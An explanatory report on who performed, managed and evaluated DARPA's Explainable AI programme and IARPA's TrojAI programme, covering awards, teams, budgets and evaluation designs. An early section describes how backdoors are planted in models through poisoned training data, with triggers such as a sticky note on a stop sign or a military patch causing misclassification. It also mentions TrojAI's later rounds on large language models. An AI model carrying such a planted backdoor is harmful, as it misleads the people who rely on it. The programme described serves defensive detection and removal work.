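# Who performed and who managed DARPA's Explainable AI programme and IARPA's TrojAI programme

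## What were the two programmes, and how do DARPA and IARPA buy research?

The Explainable AI (XAI) programme and TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, were US government research programmes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran XAI from 2017 to 2021 and paid twelve teams to work on AI systems that could explain their decisions to their users. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began TrojAI in 2020 and paid four lead organisations and their partners to find hidden, deliberately planted behaviour in AI models that somebody else had already trained. Neither agency runs its own laboratories. Universities, companies and research institutes did the work under government awards. Both agencies use the term "performer" for an organisation that holds an award or a share of one.

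### The two problems

DARPA opened its explainable AI programme with a 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Its leading example was an intelligence analyst using a system that searches a large store of video, images and text and recommends items for a closer look. Some recommendations are false alarms, and without an explanation the analyst has little basis for deciding which deserve more time and which belong in a report. Older AI systems reasoned by logical steps over symbols, and users could read a trace of those steps. Systems that learn from data, especially deep neural networks, usually perform better, but nobody can read their internal representations in that way. DARPA saw an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability and wanted learning methods that reduced it.

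The goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. Trust had to be appropriate because an explanation that led the analyst to accept false alarms would have done harm. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, listed the user's questions, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?". In a second setting, the operator of autonomous vehicles and drones has to decide which missions to hand over to them.

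TrojAI's standard example, from the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), is a classifier that recognises traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures to its training data that show stop signs with a yellow square on them, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The trained model still classifies ordinary signs correctly, including stop signs, so it passes its tests. But when someone puts a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, the model classifies it as a speed limit sign and a self-driving car goes straight through. The planted behaviour is called a trojan, or backdoor, and the sticky note is its trigger. In IARPA's military version, a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

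The programme started from the finished model because the obvious defence, cleaning the training data, can be impractical. Modern data sets can run to a billion items gathered from the public, and a buyer may never see the training data. Developers also often adapt a published model, and a trojan can survive the adaptation. Performers therefore had to write software that takes in a model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. Removing the trojan later became a second aim.

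Both programmes tried to find out what goes on inside an opaque model. TrojAI's software had to run with no human involved, and the Army Research Office excluded any detector that explained the model to a person and left the verdict to that person. That rule would have ruled out much of DARPA's approach, since the XAI programme set out to measure people's reactions.

### The agencies and whom they serve

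DARPA is part of the Department of Defense. The government created it in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and DARPA still describes its purpose as creating "technological surprise" for national security. Its budget for the 2024 fiscal year was $4.122 billion. DARPA works closely with the Army, Navy and other services. *The DARPA Model* explains that the agency does not directly serve any of them, which leaves it free to take on long-term projects that a service might think too risky. Six technical offices manage its programmes, and the XAI programme belonged to the Information Innovation Office.

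IARPA is DARPA's counterpart for intelligence. It dates from 2007 and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency. IARPA's *High-Risk High-Payoff Research* describes the same willingness to take risks as DARPA's, but its customers are the intelligence agencies, which are supposed to adopt the results. The division between DARPA and IARPA is looser than their names suggest, since DARPA's main example of a user was an intelligence analyst.

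### How a programme runs

A programme manager conceives a programme, plans it, sets its milestones and oversees the performers. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, these officials typically serve less than five years. In 2016 DARPA had about 220 government employees, nearly 100 of them programme managers, and roughly 250 programmes, or two to three for each manager. DARPA's *Our Research* says programmes last three to five years on average, after which the money goes to other priorities and the people who ran the programme usually leave.

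IARPA's managers also join and leave the agency. According to IARPA's *Leadership*, Jack Cooper led three programmes there, worked for another intelligence agency, returned in January 2025 and became deputy director in August 2026. A programme can therefore continue after the person who designed it has left. Jeff Alstott was TrojAI's programme manager when IARPA called for proposals in 2019, and Kristopher Reese held the post by the time of the final report.

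The call is a broad agency announcement (BAA), in which the agency states a problem and a goal and leaves the method to the bidders. In its BAA for XAI, DARPA divided the programme into two technical areas, building explainable systems and the psychology of explanation, and teams bid separately for each. Gunning expected about eight to twelve teams in the first area, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and a single team, probably from a university, in the second. Every team in the first area needed a machine-learning group and a group that studied how people use computers. The two groups could come from one institution or several, in any mix of universities and industry.

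TrojAI was a much smaller purchase at the start. Across all awards, it had room for eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time (at most two full-time posts in total), plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers a year. The U.S. Army Research Office issued the BAA in partnership with IARPA, and an Army contracting office handled the awards.

The two calls also filtered bidders differently. DARPA encouraged teams to send a short abstract first, but they could submit a full proposal even if its reply was discouraging. The Army Research Office required a concept paper, with three pages for the technical idea. A government panel ranked the papers, and only the highest-ranked applicants could submit full proposals. Those applicants then received one another's papers, without the budgets, in case they wanted to collaborate. This suited the plan for awardees to work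 as one "performer team", sharing code and meeting by teleconference every week, rather than compete. The Army Research Office therefore planned to choose awardees for how well their contributions fitted together, so a supporting tool that detected nothing by itself could still win funding.

An award can take several legal forms. Under a procurement contract, the government buys something for its own direct use. A grant supports research for a public purpose, and the agency largely stays out of the work. A cooperative agreement is similar, but the agency takes a substantial part in the work. "Other transactions" are agreements outside most of the ordinary procurement rules, and agencies often use them to attract companies that avoid government contracts. For the XAI programme, DARPA offered all of these except grants. TrojAI's BAA allowed contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. IARPA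 has since moved towards other transactions. In April 2026 it released five AI-focused programmes (IARPA, 2026), and Edwards (2026), in *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*, reported that they use prototype other transactions.

Each award, whatever its form, goes to one organisation, the prime, which is responsible to the government for all the work. The prime may subcontract part of it. In the XAI programme, for example, the University of California, Berkeley, was a prime, and its team included Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the software company Kitware (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019).

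Performers then work to a schedule of milestones. DARPA planned for each team to spend 18 months demonstrating its work on test problems of its own choosing, followed by 30 months in which the teams would be compared on common problems. Developers had to show working systems at months 6 and 12, go through a first evaluation in months 14 to 16, and hand over software toolkits at the end. The psychology team had to deliver a written summary of existing theories after one year and a computational model after two.

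Under TrojAI's plan, performers would submit detectors continuously rather than deliver software by set dates, and the programme would move to a harder stage whenever they reached a numerical target. The target was a log score halfway between guessing and perfection. The log score penalises a detector by −log(*p*) if the model has a trojan and by −log(1 − *p*) if it does not, where *p* is the probability that the detector gave. A perfect score is 0. When half the models have trojans, a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693, so the target was 0.347. The award ran for one base year, with an optional second year whose funding depended on satisfactory performance.

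Both agencies brought in organisations from outside the performer teams to do the testing. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator for the XAI programme, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led a group of test teams for TrojAI. DARPA did not invite bids for the evaluator's job. It also did not allow a contractor to give technical support to one of its offices and do research for the agency at the same time without prior approval or a waiver from the agency's director.

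### The kinds of organisation involved

Seven kinds of organisation recur in the two programmes.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| University | A teaching institution where graduate students do much of the research | University of California, Berkeley (XAI performer) |
| Defence contractor | A company that lives mainly on military and intelligence contracts | Peraton (TrojAI performer) |
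| Non-profit research institute | An independent body that lives on research awards and has no shareholders | SRI International (performer in both) |
| Corporate laboratory | The research arm of a commercial company | PARC, which Xerox then owned (XAI performer) |
| Government laboratory | A laboratory whose staff are public employees | Naval Research Laboratory (XAI evaluator) |
| Federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) | A centre that a university, non-profit or company runs for a federal agency, to meet a long-term need that ordinary contracts serve badly | Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (TrojAI tester) |
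| University-affiliated research centre (UARC) | A university laboratory with a long-term tie to the Defense Department, which relies on it for particular technical skills | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (TrojAI tester) |

Both BAAs barred FFRDCs and government laboratories from bidding, even as subcontractors, unless they could show that the private sector could not do the work and cite the legal authority that let them compete. An FFRDC also needed a letter from its sponsoring agency. These organisations' privileged access to government is awkward in a rival bidder but useful in an evaluator, so their role in testing is not very surprising. TrojAI's test teams came from NIST, the Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories, another FFRDC.

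Publication terms matter most to universities, because their students and junior staff need to publish papers. Both programmes were open in this respect. DARPA expected that bidders could meet its goals with fundamental research and did not plan to restrict what they published. IARPA wanted TrojAI's source code in a public repository under a permissive licence. Both programmes also allowed foreign universities to take part, so Amsterdam was able to work on an American defence project.

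### Timeline

DARPA formulated the XAI programme in 2015, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). It published the BAA the day before the proposers' day, a briefing where an agency presents a programme to possible bidders. IARPA left more time, as Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) described a TrojAI solicitation in December 2018, five months before the final BAA. Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019) noted that industry had sent comments. The later TrojAI dates come from the programme's final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

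| Date | XAI programme | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DARPA formulates the programme | |
| August 2016 | BAA (10 August) and proposers' day (11 August) | |
| November 2016 | Deadline for proposals | |
| May 2017 | Work begins | |
| Autumn 2018 | First formal evaluations | |
| December 2018 | | First public announcement |
| February 2019 | | Proposers' day |
| May 2019 | | BAA (2 May) and deadline for concept papers (31 May) |
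| July 2019 | | Deadline for invited proposals |
| 2020 | | Work begins; early test rounds use image classifiers |
| 2021 | Programme ends | |
| 2022 | | IARPA adds a second phase, with more kinds of AI and trojan removal |
| 2024 | | Rounds on large language models and on trojan removal |
| January 2026 | | Final report |

The XAI programme ran for the four years DARPA had planned, but TrojAI ran longer than its planned two years, and Reese and colleagues count four years of test rounds. The field changed a great deal in that time. When IARPA held TrojAI's proposers' day, the plan was to begin with small images and perhaps go on to audio and text. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, that same month. The programme could study large language models only after February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first such models whose weights researchers could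 obtain and inspect. By then TrojAI was in its second phase, which IARPA had added in 2022.

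## Who won awards in DARPA's Explainable AI programme?

DARPA made twelve awards in the XAI programme. Eleven went to teams that would build explainable systems, a number near the top of the range Gunning had expected, and one went to a team that would study the psychology of explanation. Of the prime contractors for the eleven development teams, seven were universities, three were companies (Charles River Analytics, PARC and Raytheon BBN) and one was a non-profit research institute, SRI International. The psychology award went to another non-profit, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC).

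The table follows DARPA's programme update of November 2017, six months into the work. The principal investigator leads the work under an award. "Data analytics" covers the intelligence analyst's problem of sifting video, images and text, and "autonomy" covers the operator's problem of directing vehicles and other systems that act on their own.

| Prime | Partners | Principal investigator | Technical approach | Challenge area |
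|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Boston University, University of Amsterdam, Kitware | Trevor Darrell | Deep networks that explain themselves, partly by reasoning about the user's beliefs | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | University of Massachusetts, Brown University, Roth Cognitive Engineering | Brian Ruttenberg | Experiments on a trained model to learn its causes and effects, told as a narrative | Both |
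| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Oregon State University, Michigan State University | Song-Chun Zhu | Graphs of parts and wholes joined to neural networks and logic | Both |
| Oregon State University | None | Alan Fern | Programs with learned decision points, and tools for testing them | Autonomy |
| PARC | Carnegie Mellon University, University of Edinburgh, University of Michigan, West Point | Mark Stefik | Neural networks linked to a model of human thinking | Autonomy |
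| Carnegie Mellon University | Stanford University | Geoff Gordon | Explainable reinforcement learning | Autonomy |
| SRI International | University of Toronto, University of Guelph, University of California, San Diego | Giedrius Burachas and Mohamed Amer | Deep networks that show the evidence for an answer | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Georgia Tech, MIT, University of Texas at Austin | William Ferguson | Deep networks with labelled neurons; explanations in the form of arguments | Data analytics |
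| University of Texas at Dallas | UCLA, Texas A&M University, Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi | Vibhav Gogate | Probabilistic logic models that users can inspect and correct | Data analytics |
| Texas A&M University | Washington State University | Xia Hu | Simple models that mimic deep ones | Data analytics |
| Rutgers University | None | Patrick Shafto | Choosing the training examples that best explain a decision | Data analytics |
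| IHMC | MacroCognition, Michigan Technological University | Robert Hoffman | Theory, computational model and experiments | Psychology of explanation |

### Who worked under whom

Counting only primes understates the universities' part in the programme, because the four developer primes that were not universities all subcontracted to universities. Raytheon BBN led a team with MIT, Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, and SRI led one with Toronto, Guelph and San Diego. Six of the eleven developer teams consisted entirely of universities. Berkeley was the only university prime with a company on its team, the software firm Kitware. The developer teams included 23 universities, five companies, SRI and the US Military Academy at West Point.

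The senior researchers DARPA named give a rough idea of where each team's expertise came from. On Raytheon BBN's team, only Ferguson came from the company. The other four came from its three university partners, so naming only Raytheon BBN as the award winner is rather incomplete. PARC supplied two of its team's seven, SRI five of ten, and Charles River five of eight. The lists leave out students and engineers, and they don't show how the prime contractors divided the money.

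Four universities (Carnegie Mellon, UCLA, Oregon State and Texas A&M) each led one team and were a subcontractor on another. Eric Ragan of Texas A&M was on both the Texas A&M and Dallas teams. Lists of winners therefore vary with what the writer counts. For example, Oregon State's 2017 news release listed Georgia Tech, MIT and Stanford among the other major universities chosen, and all three were subcontractors.

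Five partner institutions on the developer teams were outside the United States, and none was a prime contractor. Zeynep Akata at Amsterdam worked with Berkeley, Subramanian Ramamoorthy at Edinburgh with PARC, and Parag Singla at IIT Delhi with Dallas. SRI's two Canadian partners were Toronto, with Richard Zemel, Sanja Fidler and David Duvenaud, and Guelph, with Graham Taylor. The psychology team also listed Simon Attfield of Middlesex University in London.

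Oregon State covered both required specialities, machine learning and human-computer interaction, with eight of its own computer scientists. Rutgers named two people, Shafto and Scott Cheng-Hsin Yang, and relied on its own research into how people learn from examples.

The psychology team was small too. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists its members as Hoffman, Gary Klein of the firm MacroCognition, Shane Mueller of Michigan Tech and Clancey himself. DARPA's list was longer and included Peter Pirolli of IHMC and an Air Force colonel, Timothy Cullen. The team started from naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide under real working conditions. It reviewed the literature in psychology and the philosophy of science, collected cases of people explaining complex systems to one another, and advised the developers and the evaluator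 on how to test an explanation.

### Three strategies for one trade-off

DARPA picked eleven projects that took different approaches. It illustrated the trade-off between accuracy and explainability with a chart that put deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. The chart was "notional", meaning that DARPA based it on judgement rather than measurements. According to Gunning and Aha, the programme was meant to give future developers a range of options along this trade-off. Developers could choose a deep network with better explanations if they needed accuracy, or a more accurate version of a simple model if they needed clarity.

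The plan had three strategies:

- **Deep explanation** changes a deep network, or adds to it, so that it learns features people can understand or produces explanations along with its answers.
- **Interpretable models** have a structure that people can read from the start, and the research effort goes into making them more accurate.
- **Model induction** leaves the original model alone. Researchers experiment on it and infer a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way.

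DARPA listed six teams under deep explanation: Berkeley, SRI, Raytheon BBN, Oregon State, PARC and Charles River. SRI's networks used attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of an input more weight than others, which let the system show a user which parts of a picture had influenced its answer. At Oregon State, a programmer wrote an ordinary program but left some choices open, and a neural network learned to make each one by trial and error in a simulator. The team then trained a second network to reduce each decision to a few features that human experts could examine and name.

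The Dallas team used interpretable models called "tractable probabilistic logic models", a family that includes decision trees. Users could debug these models or add background knowledge to them. The UCLA team's and-or graphs are also interpretable, although the team combined them with deep networks. In such a graph, an "and" node breaks a scene or task into its parts and an "or" node lists the alternatives. UCLA's system could explain a decision by its parts, by what would have happened otherwise, or by the costs and benefits it weighed.

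Rutgers and Charles River, which also appears under another heading, used model induction. Charles River's software searched inside a trained network for traces of concepts that a user would recognise, added or removed each concept, and recorded the effect on the output. It built a causal model from the results, and an interface presented this model to the user as a story. DARPA described this as treating the network as a "grey box", because the method used some of the network's internals. Rutgers explained a model's decisions with examples from the training data. If a model classified a face as angry, the system would pick out a few similar and dissimilar faces, chosen so that a person would draw the same conclusion from them as the model had.

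The last two teams are harder to classify. Texas A&M used a deep network to make predictions and trained a simpler, "shallow" model to copy the network and supply the explanations, which is effectively model induction. Carnegie Mellon worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The team wanted to create policies (rules for choosing actions) that were explainable from the start, which fits interpretable models, and to find ways to explain existing policies that people could not understand, which fits model induction.

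An interpretable model is its own explanation, but it may be less accurate. A model produced by induction only approximates the original, so it can be easy to read and still be wrong about the original. Some forms of deep explanation have the same weakness. Gunning and Aha describe training a second network to generate explanations, much as a network captions photographs, without identifying what the first network's features mean. The second network can produce a sensible reason that played no part in the decision. Using several strategies gave some protection if one failed, though more than half of the developer teams relied at least partly on deep explanation.

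### Berkeley, Raytheon BBN and PARC

Berkeley's team was one of the three that took on both challenge areas. Its Deeply Explainable AI project treated producing accurate explanations and choosing the ones a user needs as separate problems. The researchers used two kinds of model to produce explanations. One was an additional network that learned to explain an existing network whose internal values have no obvious meaning. The other was a neural module network, which combines small networks with known functions, such as finding an object and then comparing it with another, so that the sequence of steps serves as an explanation.

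Berkeley called an explanation "reflexive" if it came straight from the AI system without a model of the user, and "rational" if it took account of what the user already believed. A passenger in a self-driving car, for instance, does not need to hear why the car stopped at a red light, but may want to know why it stopped on an empty road.

In 2017 the Berkeley team planned to work on autonomy with the drone simulator ArduPilot and with OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. By the time Gunning and Aha wrote their account, the team had switched to driving and the strategy game StarCraft II. For data analytics it used visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about a picture. Several other teams, including Raytheon BBN and SRI, also chose this task.

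Raytheon BBN, a research subsidiary of the defence contractor Raytheon, worked only on data analytics. Its Explainable Question Answering System, or EQUAS, relied on matching individual neurons in a network to things people have words for. If the neurons for wheels and handlebars were active when the system recognised a bicycle, it could answer that "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The team's MIT researchers worked on this labelling. They could also draw an "audit trail", the path of the most strongly activated neurons leading to an output. Another technique highlighted the regions of the picture that most influenced the answer.

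DARPA described four modes of explanation in EQUAS, which the team took from the study of argument and of teaching. The system could state its reasons in words, highlight part of the picture, show similar cases from its training data, or give reasons against the answers it had rejected. The fourth mode is unusual among the programme's designs. If a user mistakes a bicycle for a motorcycle, pointing out the wheels helps little because motorcycles have them too, so the user needs a reason that distinguishes the two. Users could switch between modes and ask for more detail. The early tests used still pictures, with video to follow.

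PARC's team worked only on autonomy and had to explain a whole flight. Its system, COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), was meant to explain to users what the AI controlling a simulated drone had learned to do. According to Printed Electronics Now (2017), the main idea was to establish common ground between the concepts people use and the capabilities the machine had learned. A neural network might learn a useful pattern of flying that pilots have no word for, and the pilot and the system would then need shared terms before the system could explain it.

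COGLE had three layers. Neural networks in the learning layer found patterns in the drone's situations and actions. The cognitive layer translated these patterns into symbols that people could use, using ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, and Christian Lebiere were on the team at Carnegie Mellon. The explanation layer provided the displays that users saw. One traced the drone's mission on a map and divided the flight path into segments that the system could explain one at a time. Another let users assess the drone's competence and predict its performance on a mission. PARC planned to test COGLE with drone operators and analysts, and designed it so that test pilots could train it further.

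These three projects tackled quite different problems. EQUAS had to justify an answer about a picture, while COGLE had to convey what a drone could be trusted to do next. A common test was difficult because a score from one would have meant little for the other.

### What the awards were worth

Few performers published the size of their awards. Charles River Analytics announced a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, and *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reported the same figure in June 2017. That month, Interaksyon's *Researchers tasked to make artificial intelligence explain itself* (2017) put Oregon State's award at $6.5 million over four years. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* later put it at $7.1 million over the same period. DARPA may have added money after the start, but neither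 account explains the difference. PARC said only that it had a "multi-million dollar contract".

The range Gunning had given bidders came to between $3.2 million and $8 million for each developer team over four years. Charles River's award was at the top of that range, and Oregon State's was in the upper half.

Only one partner's share of the award to IHMC's psychology team is known. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) gave it as $808,450 over four years. Mueller was working on the IHMC team, although the announcement reads as if his award were separate. DARPA's programme update and budget documents contain no total for IHMC's award, or for those of Berkeley, UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, SRI, Raytheon BBN, Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers.

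Each year DARPA sends Congress a justification of its spending, with a line for every programme, and these documents give totals for Explainable AI. The US government's fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2017 included the programme's first five months. Later documents revise the earlier figures.

| Fiscal year | May 2017 document | February 2018 document | March 2019 document |
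|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.000 million | $11.090 million | |
| 2018 | $23.840 million (request) | $18.446 million | $17.446 million |
| 2019 | | $22.000 million (request) | $18.830 million |
| 2020 | | | $26.050 million (request) |

The programme had about $47.4 million in its first three fiscal years, based on the latest figure for each year. The 2020 request would have brought the total to about $73.4 million, excluding any 2021 funding. DARPA (2019) said the increase it requested for 2020 was for continued development, faster integration and more testing.

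These totals suggest that Charles River received more money than most teams. Eleven developer teams at $2 million a year each would have cost $22 million a year, more than the whole programme had in fiscal 2018 or 2019. The comparison is rough because DARPA may not have spread each team's payments evenly over the years.

The 2018 figure for XAI fell from $23.8 million to $18.4 million, probably more because the programme had narrowed than because DARPA had lost confidence in its teams. In its first justification, DARPA (2017) noted that the programme had previously been called Understanding Machine Intelligence, and the plans for 2018 still went well beyond explanation. They included work on keeping autonomous systems predictable in uncertain and hostile surroundings. Nine months later, DARPA (2018) listed a new programme, Assured Autonomy, as an "outgrowth" of XAI, with $14.7 million for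 2018. The total for that part of the budget stayed the same because DARPA had cut the same amount from existing programmes, with $5.4 million coming from XAI and $9.3 million from two language programmes.

### Changes after the first phase

No team appears to have left. The first phase ended in late 2018, and in their 2019 account Gunning and Aha list the same eleven developer primes, with IHMC still responsible for the psychology. DARPA still counted eleven developer teams when the programme closed in 2021. Gunning and Aha also name most of the same partners. On PARC's team, they list the Army Cyber Institute, which is based at West Point, instead of the academy. They do not mention Stanford on Carnegie Mellon's team or Roth Cognitive Engineering on Charles River's, though this does not necessarily mean that either had left.

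Some teams made smaller changes. The 2017 update listed Geoff Gordon as Carnegie Mellon's principal investigator, but Gunning and Aha thank Zico Kolter, who was already on the team, in that role. At Charles River, they thank Avi Pfeffer alongside Ruttenberg. SRI's project, originally called DARE, had become DARE/X-GANS, after generative adversarial networks, which learn about data by learning to generate it. The SRI team had listed these networks among its methods in 2017, so the new name marked a change of emphasis more than a new direction.

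Some teams also changed their test problems, as the rules of the first phase allowed. Charles River had planned to use Minecraft and StarCraft, but its first game demonstration used Amidar, a much simpler Atari game, and StarCraft II was planned for later. UCLA added a driving game to its work with simulated robots.

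## How did DARPA and the Naval Research Laboratory manage and evaluate the Explainable AI teams?

David Gunning created the XAI programme and managed it until 2019, roughly the midpoint of its four years. Matt Turek then managed it until it ended. DARPA planned to have its evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), compare the teams' systems on common test problems, but dropped the plan. Each team ran its own user studies, and by the final year NRL was scoring how well those studies were designed.

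### The two programme managers

Gunning had master's degrees in computer science and cognitive psychology, two of the fields the programme tried to bring together. He had managed DARPA programmes before, including one that produced the technology behind Apple's Siri. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and analysing strategies before it published the BAA. The paper is an insider account by the two programme managers, together with Eric Vorm of NRL and Yunyan Wang, a support contractor. Gunning was in charge while DARPA chose the twelve teams and took them through the first evaluation.

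Turek had joined DARPA in July 2018, and his other programmes included two on detecting manipulated media. He took over the XAI teams and oversaw the last two evaluations and the final software toolkit. During his time the programme also worked with IARPA, applying explanation tools to TrojAI's poisoned models. DARPA funded Oregon State's team for a year beyond the planned four. Alan Fern, who led that team, told the university that the team's results had impressed DARPA. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still named Turek as project lead in May 2022.

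Both managers had worked for organisations that became performers. Gunning had been a programme director at PARC, and Turek had led a computer vision team at Kitware, Berkeley's subcontractor. DARPA chose PARC while Gunning was managing the programme, but Berkeley's team already had its award when Turek arrived. Such overlaps are likely when an agency hires its managers for short terms from the field it funds.

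DARPA's routine supervision was fairly heavy. It scheduled six programme reviews, three of them in the first year, and told teams to expect a site visit at least once a year. Each team had to report monthly on its progress, its spending and any problems that needed the government's attention. DARPA left contracting to other parts of the Defense Department. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) named a Navy command and the Air Force Research Laboratory as contracting agencies, and IHMC's award came through the Air Force.

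### Who was responsible for what

Each of the eleven developer teams had to build an explainable model, which makes the decisions, and an explanation interface, which presents the reasons to a user. DARPA told bidders that it would weigh the two equally and judge the system as a whole. A team could propose a new interface for an existing kind of model.

IHMC supplied the theory and the measures. DARPA wanted IHMC to produce a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, which would have let developers screen explanations on a computer before trying them on people. Gunning and Aha's 2019 schedule already listed a "theoretical" model in its place, and Gunning and colleagues later called the computational model "a bridge too far". IHMC instead produced descriptive models, which set out the stages of an explanation and what to measure at each.

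NRL was the independent evaluator and had no system of its own in the programme, but it worked closely with the teams that did. David Aha, an AI researcher who ran the Navy's centre for applied AI research, led the evaluation team in the first phase. Vorm, a specialist in how people work with machines, led it by the final year. NRL also used a contractor, Knexus Research. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a May 2019 report on the first evaluation, which Aha wrote with two Knexus employees. XAITK, the website of the programme's toolkit, lists evaluation as a third technical area, alongside the two that teams had bid for.

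### Two phases and three evaluations

The 18-month first phase, Technology Demonstrations, ended with the evaluations of autumn 2018, and the teams presented the results at a programme meeting that winter. DARPA planned two more evaluations, a year apart, for the 30-month second phase so that teams could revise their systems in between.

The last milestone was the software. DARPA asked for source code and an architecture into which users could plug parts from different teams, and NRL had to check and accept each team's toolkit. The programme ended with a public XAI Toolkit that collects the teams' code, papers and reports, which is useful to other researchers but less integrated than the architecture DARPA asked for.

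### How an evaluation worked

NRL and IHMC wrote a template for the first evaluation, and each team fitted its own experiment to it. Gunning and Aha describe the sequence:

1. The team selects a test problem in data analytics or autonomy.
2. It trains an explainable model on the problem.
3. It measures how well the model performs without a user.
4. It joins the model to the explanation interface.
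5. People use the complete system to carry out a set task.
6. The team measures what the explanations did for them.

The template had four experimental conditions. In one, people used the team's system with its explanations switched off. In another, the system explained every decision or action. A partial condition left out some of the explanation, and a control condition replaced the team's system with a state-of-the-art one that could not produce explanations.

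The underlying AI is the same with full explanations and with none, so any difference in results between those two conditions comes from the explanations. Comparing partial with full explanations indicates which features people use. The control addresses DARPA's concern about the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. If people do worse with the explainable system when its explanations are turned off than with the control, the team may have given up performance to make its model explainable. Without that comparison, an explanation could appear to help when it was only making up for a weaker AI.

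NRL took its measures of explanation from IHMC's model.

| Measure | What it captures | How a study can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets general standards such as clarity and precision | Independent judges complete a checklist |
| Explanation satisfaction | Whether users feel that they understand the system | Users rate statements after working with it |
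| Mental model | What users actually understand about the system | Users predict its decisions in new situations |
| Task performance | Whether users do their own job better | The study scores their work |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether users know when to follow the system and when not to | The study compares their choices with the system's errors |

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, the IHMC team (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offered a hypothesis about how these measures are connected. A good and satisfying explanation should improve the user's mental model, meaning their picture of how the system works, which should then lead to better performance and appropriate trust. Each step can fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), an account of Charles River's work, reported that participants formed "fantastically wrong"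 mental models, which were often hard to dislodge. A user with such a model may still be satisfied, so a study that measured only satisfaction would miss the problem.

Trust also needs to be measured separately from task performance. Suppose an analyst receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are false alarms. An analyst who accepts them all is right 80 times. With explanations, the analyst rejects 12 of the false alarms but also 4 of the sound recommendations, and is right 88 times. A trust measure also records the eight cases where the analyst still trusted the system wrongly and the four where the analyst began to doubt it wrongly. A questionnaire asking how much the analyst trusts the system would not detect either kind of error.

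DARPA's original list had one more item, "correctability", which covered whether users could find and fix the system's mistakes. DARPA marked it as extra credit because most machine-learning methods of the time did not support such corrections. The measures for the first evaluation do not include correctability, or how curiosity leads people to seek explanations, which IHMC had wanted to study.

### Testing the satisfaction scale

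IHMC had to show that its measures worked before the teams could rely on them. For the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues had 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers rate each draft statement as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. One statement was "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying."

The researchers turned the answers into a content validity ratio. If *n* of *N* raters think a statement belongs in the scale, the ratio is (*n* − *N*/2) ÷ (*N*/2). It is −1 if nobody does, 0 if half do and +1 if everybody does. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates, or about 80% and 72% approval. The paper cites guidance that the average should be at least 0.50, but Hoffman and colleagues considered agreement reasonably high, given the number of raters. They had counted "useful" as well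 as "essential" answers as approval, which made a high ratio easier to reach. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing.

They then checked whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. They used good explanations that experts had helped to produce, and wrote bad ones with sparse text, irrelevant details and some false statements. Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC rated the explanations, which covered cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The gap was large but, with only eight raters, it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

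Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but the evidence supports only the claim that people probably give lower ratings to deliberately poor explanations. The experiment did not test whether the scale could distinguish between two competent explanations, which is what developers needed.

### An example from Oregon State

Oregon State's team built an AI that played a strategy game, and wanted to know whether users could judge when to let it decide for them. The team explained the AI's moves in two ways. A saliency explanation highlights the parts of the game that most influenced the AI's choice. A reward explanation breaks down the gains and losses the AI predicts for each option, so a user can see, for example, that it attacked one target because it predicted less damage in return.

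The researchers compared four versions of the same system: one with no explanations, one with saliency only, one with rewards only and one with both. These closely fit NRL's template. The first is the condition without explanations, the middle two are partial conditions, and the last is the full condition.

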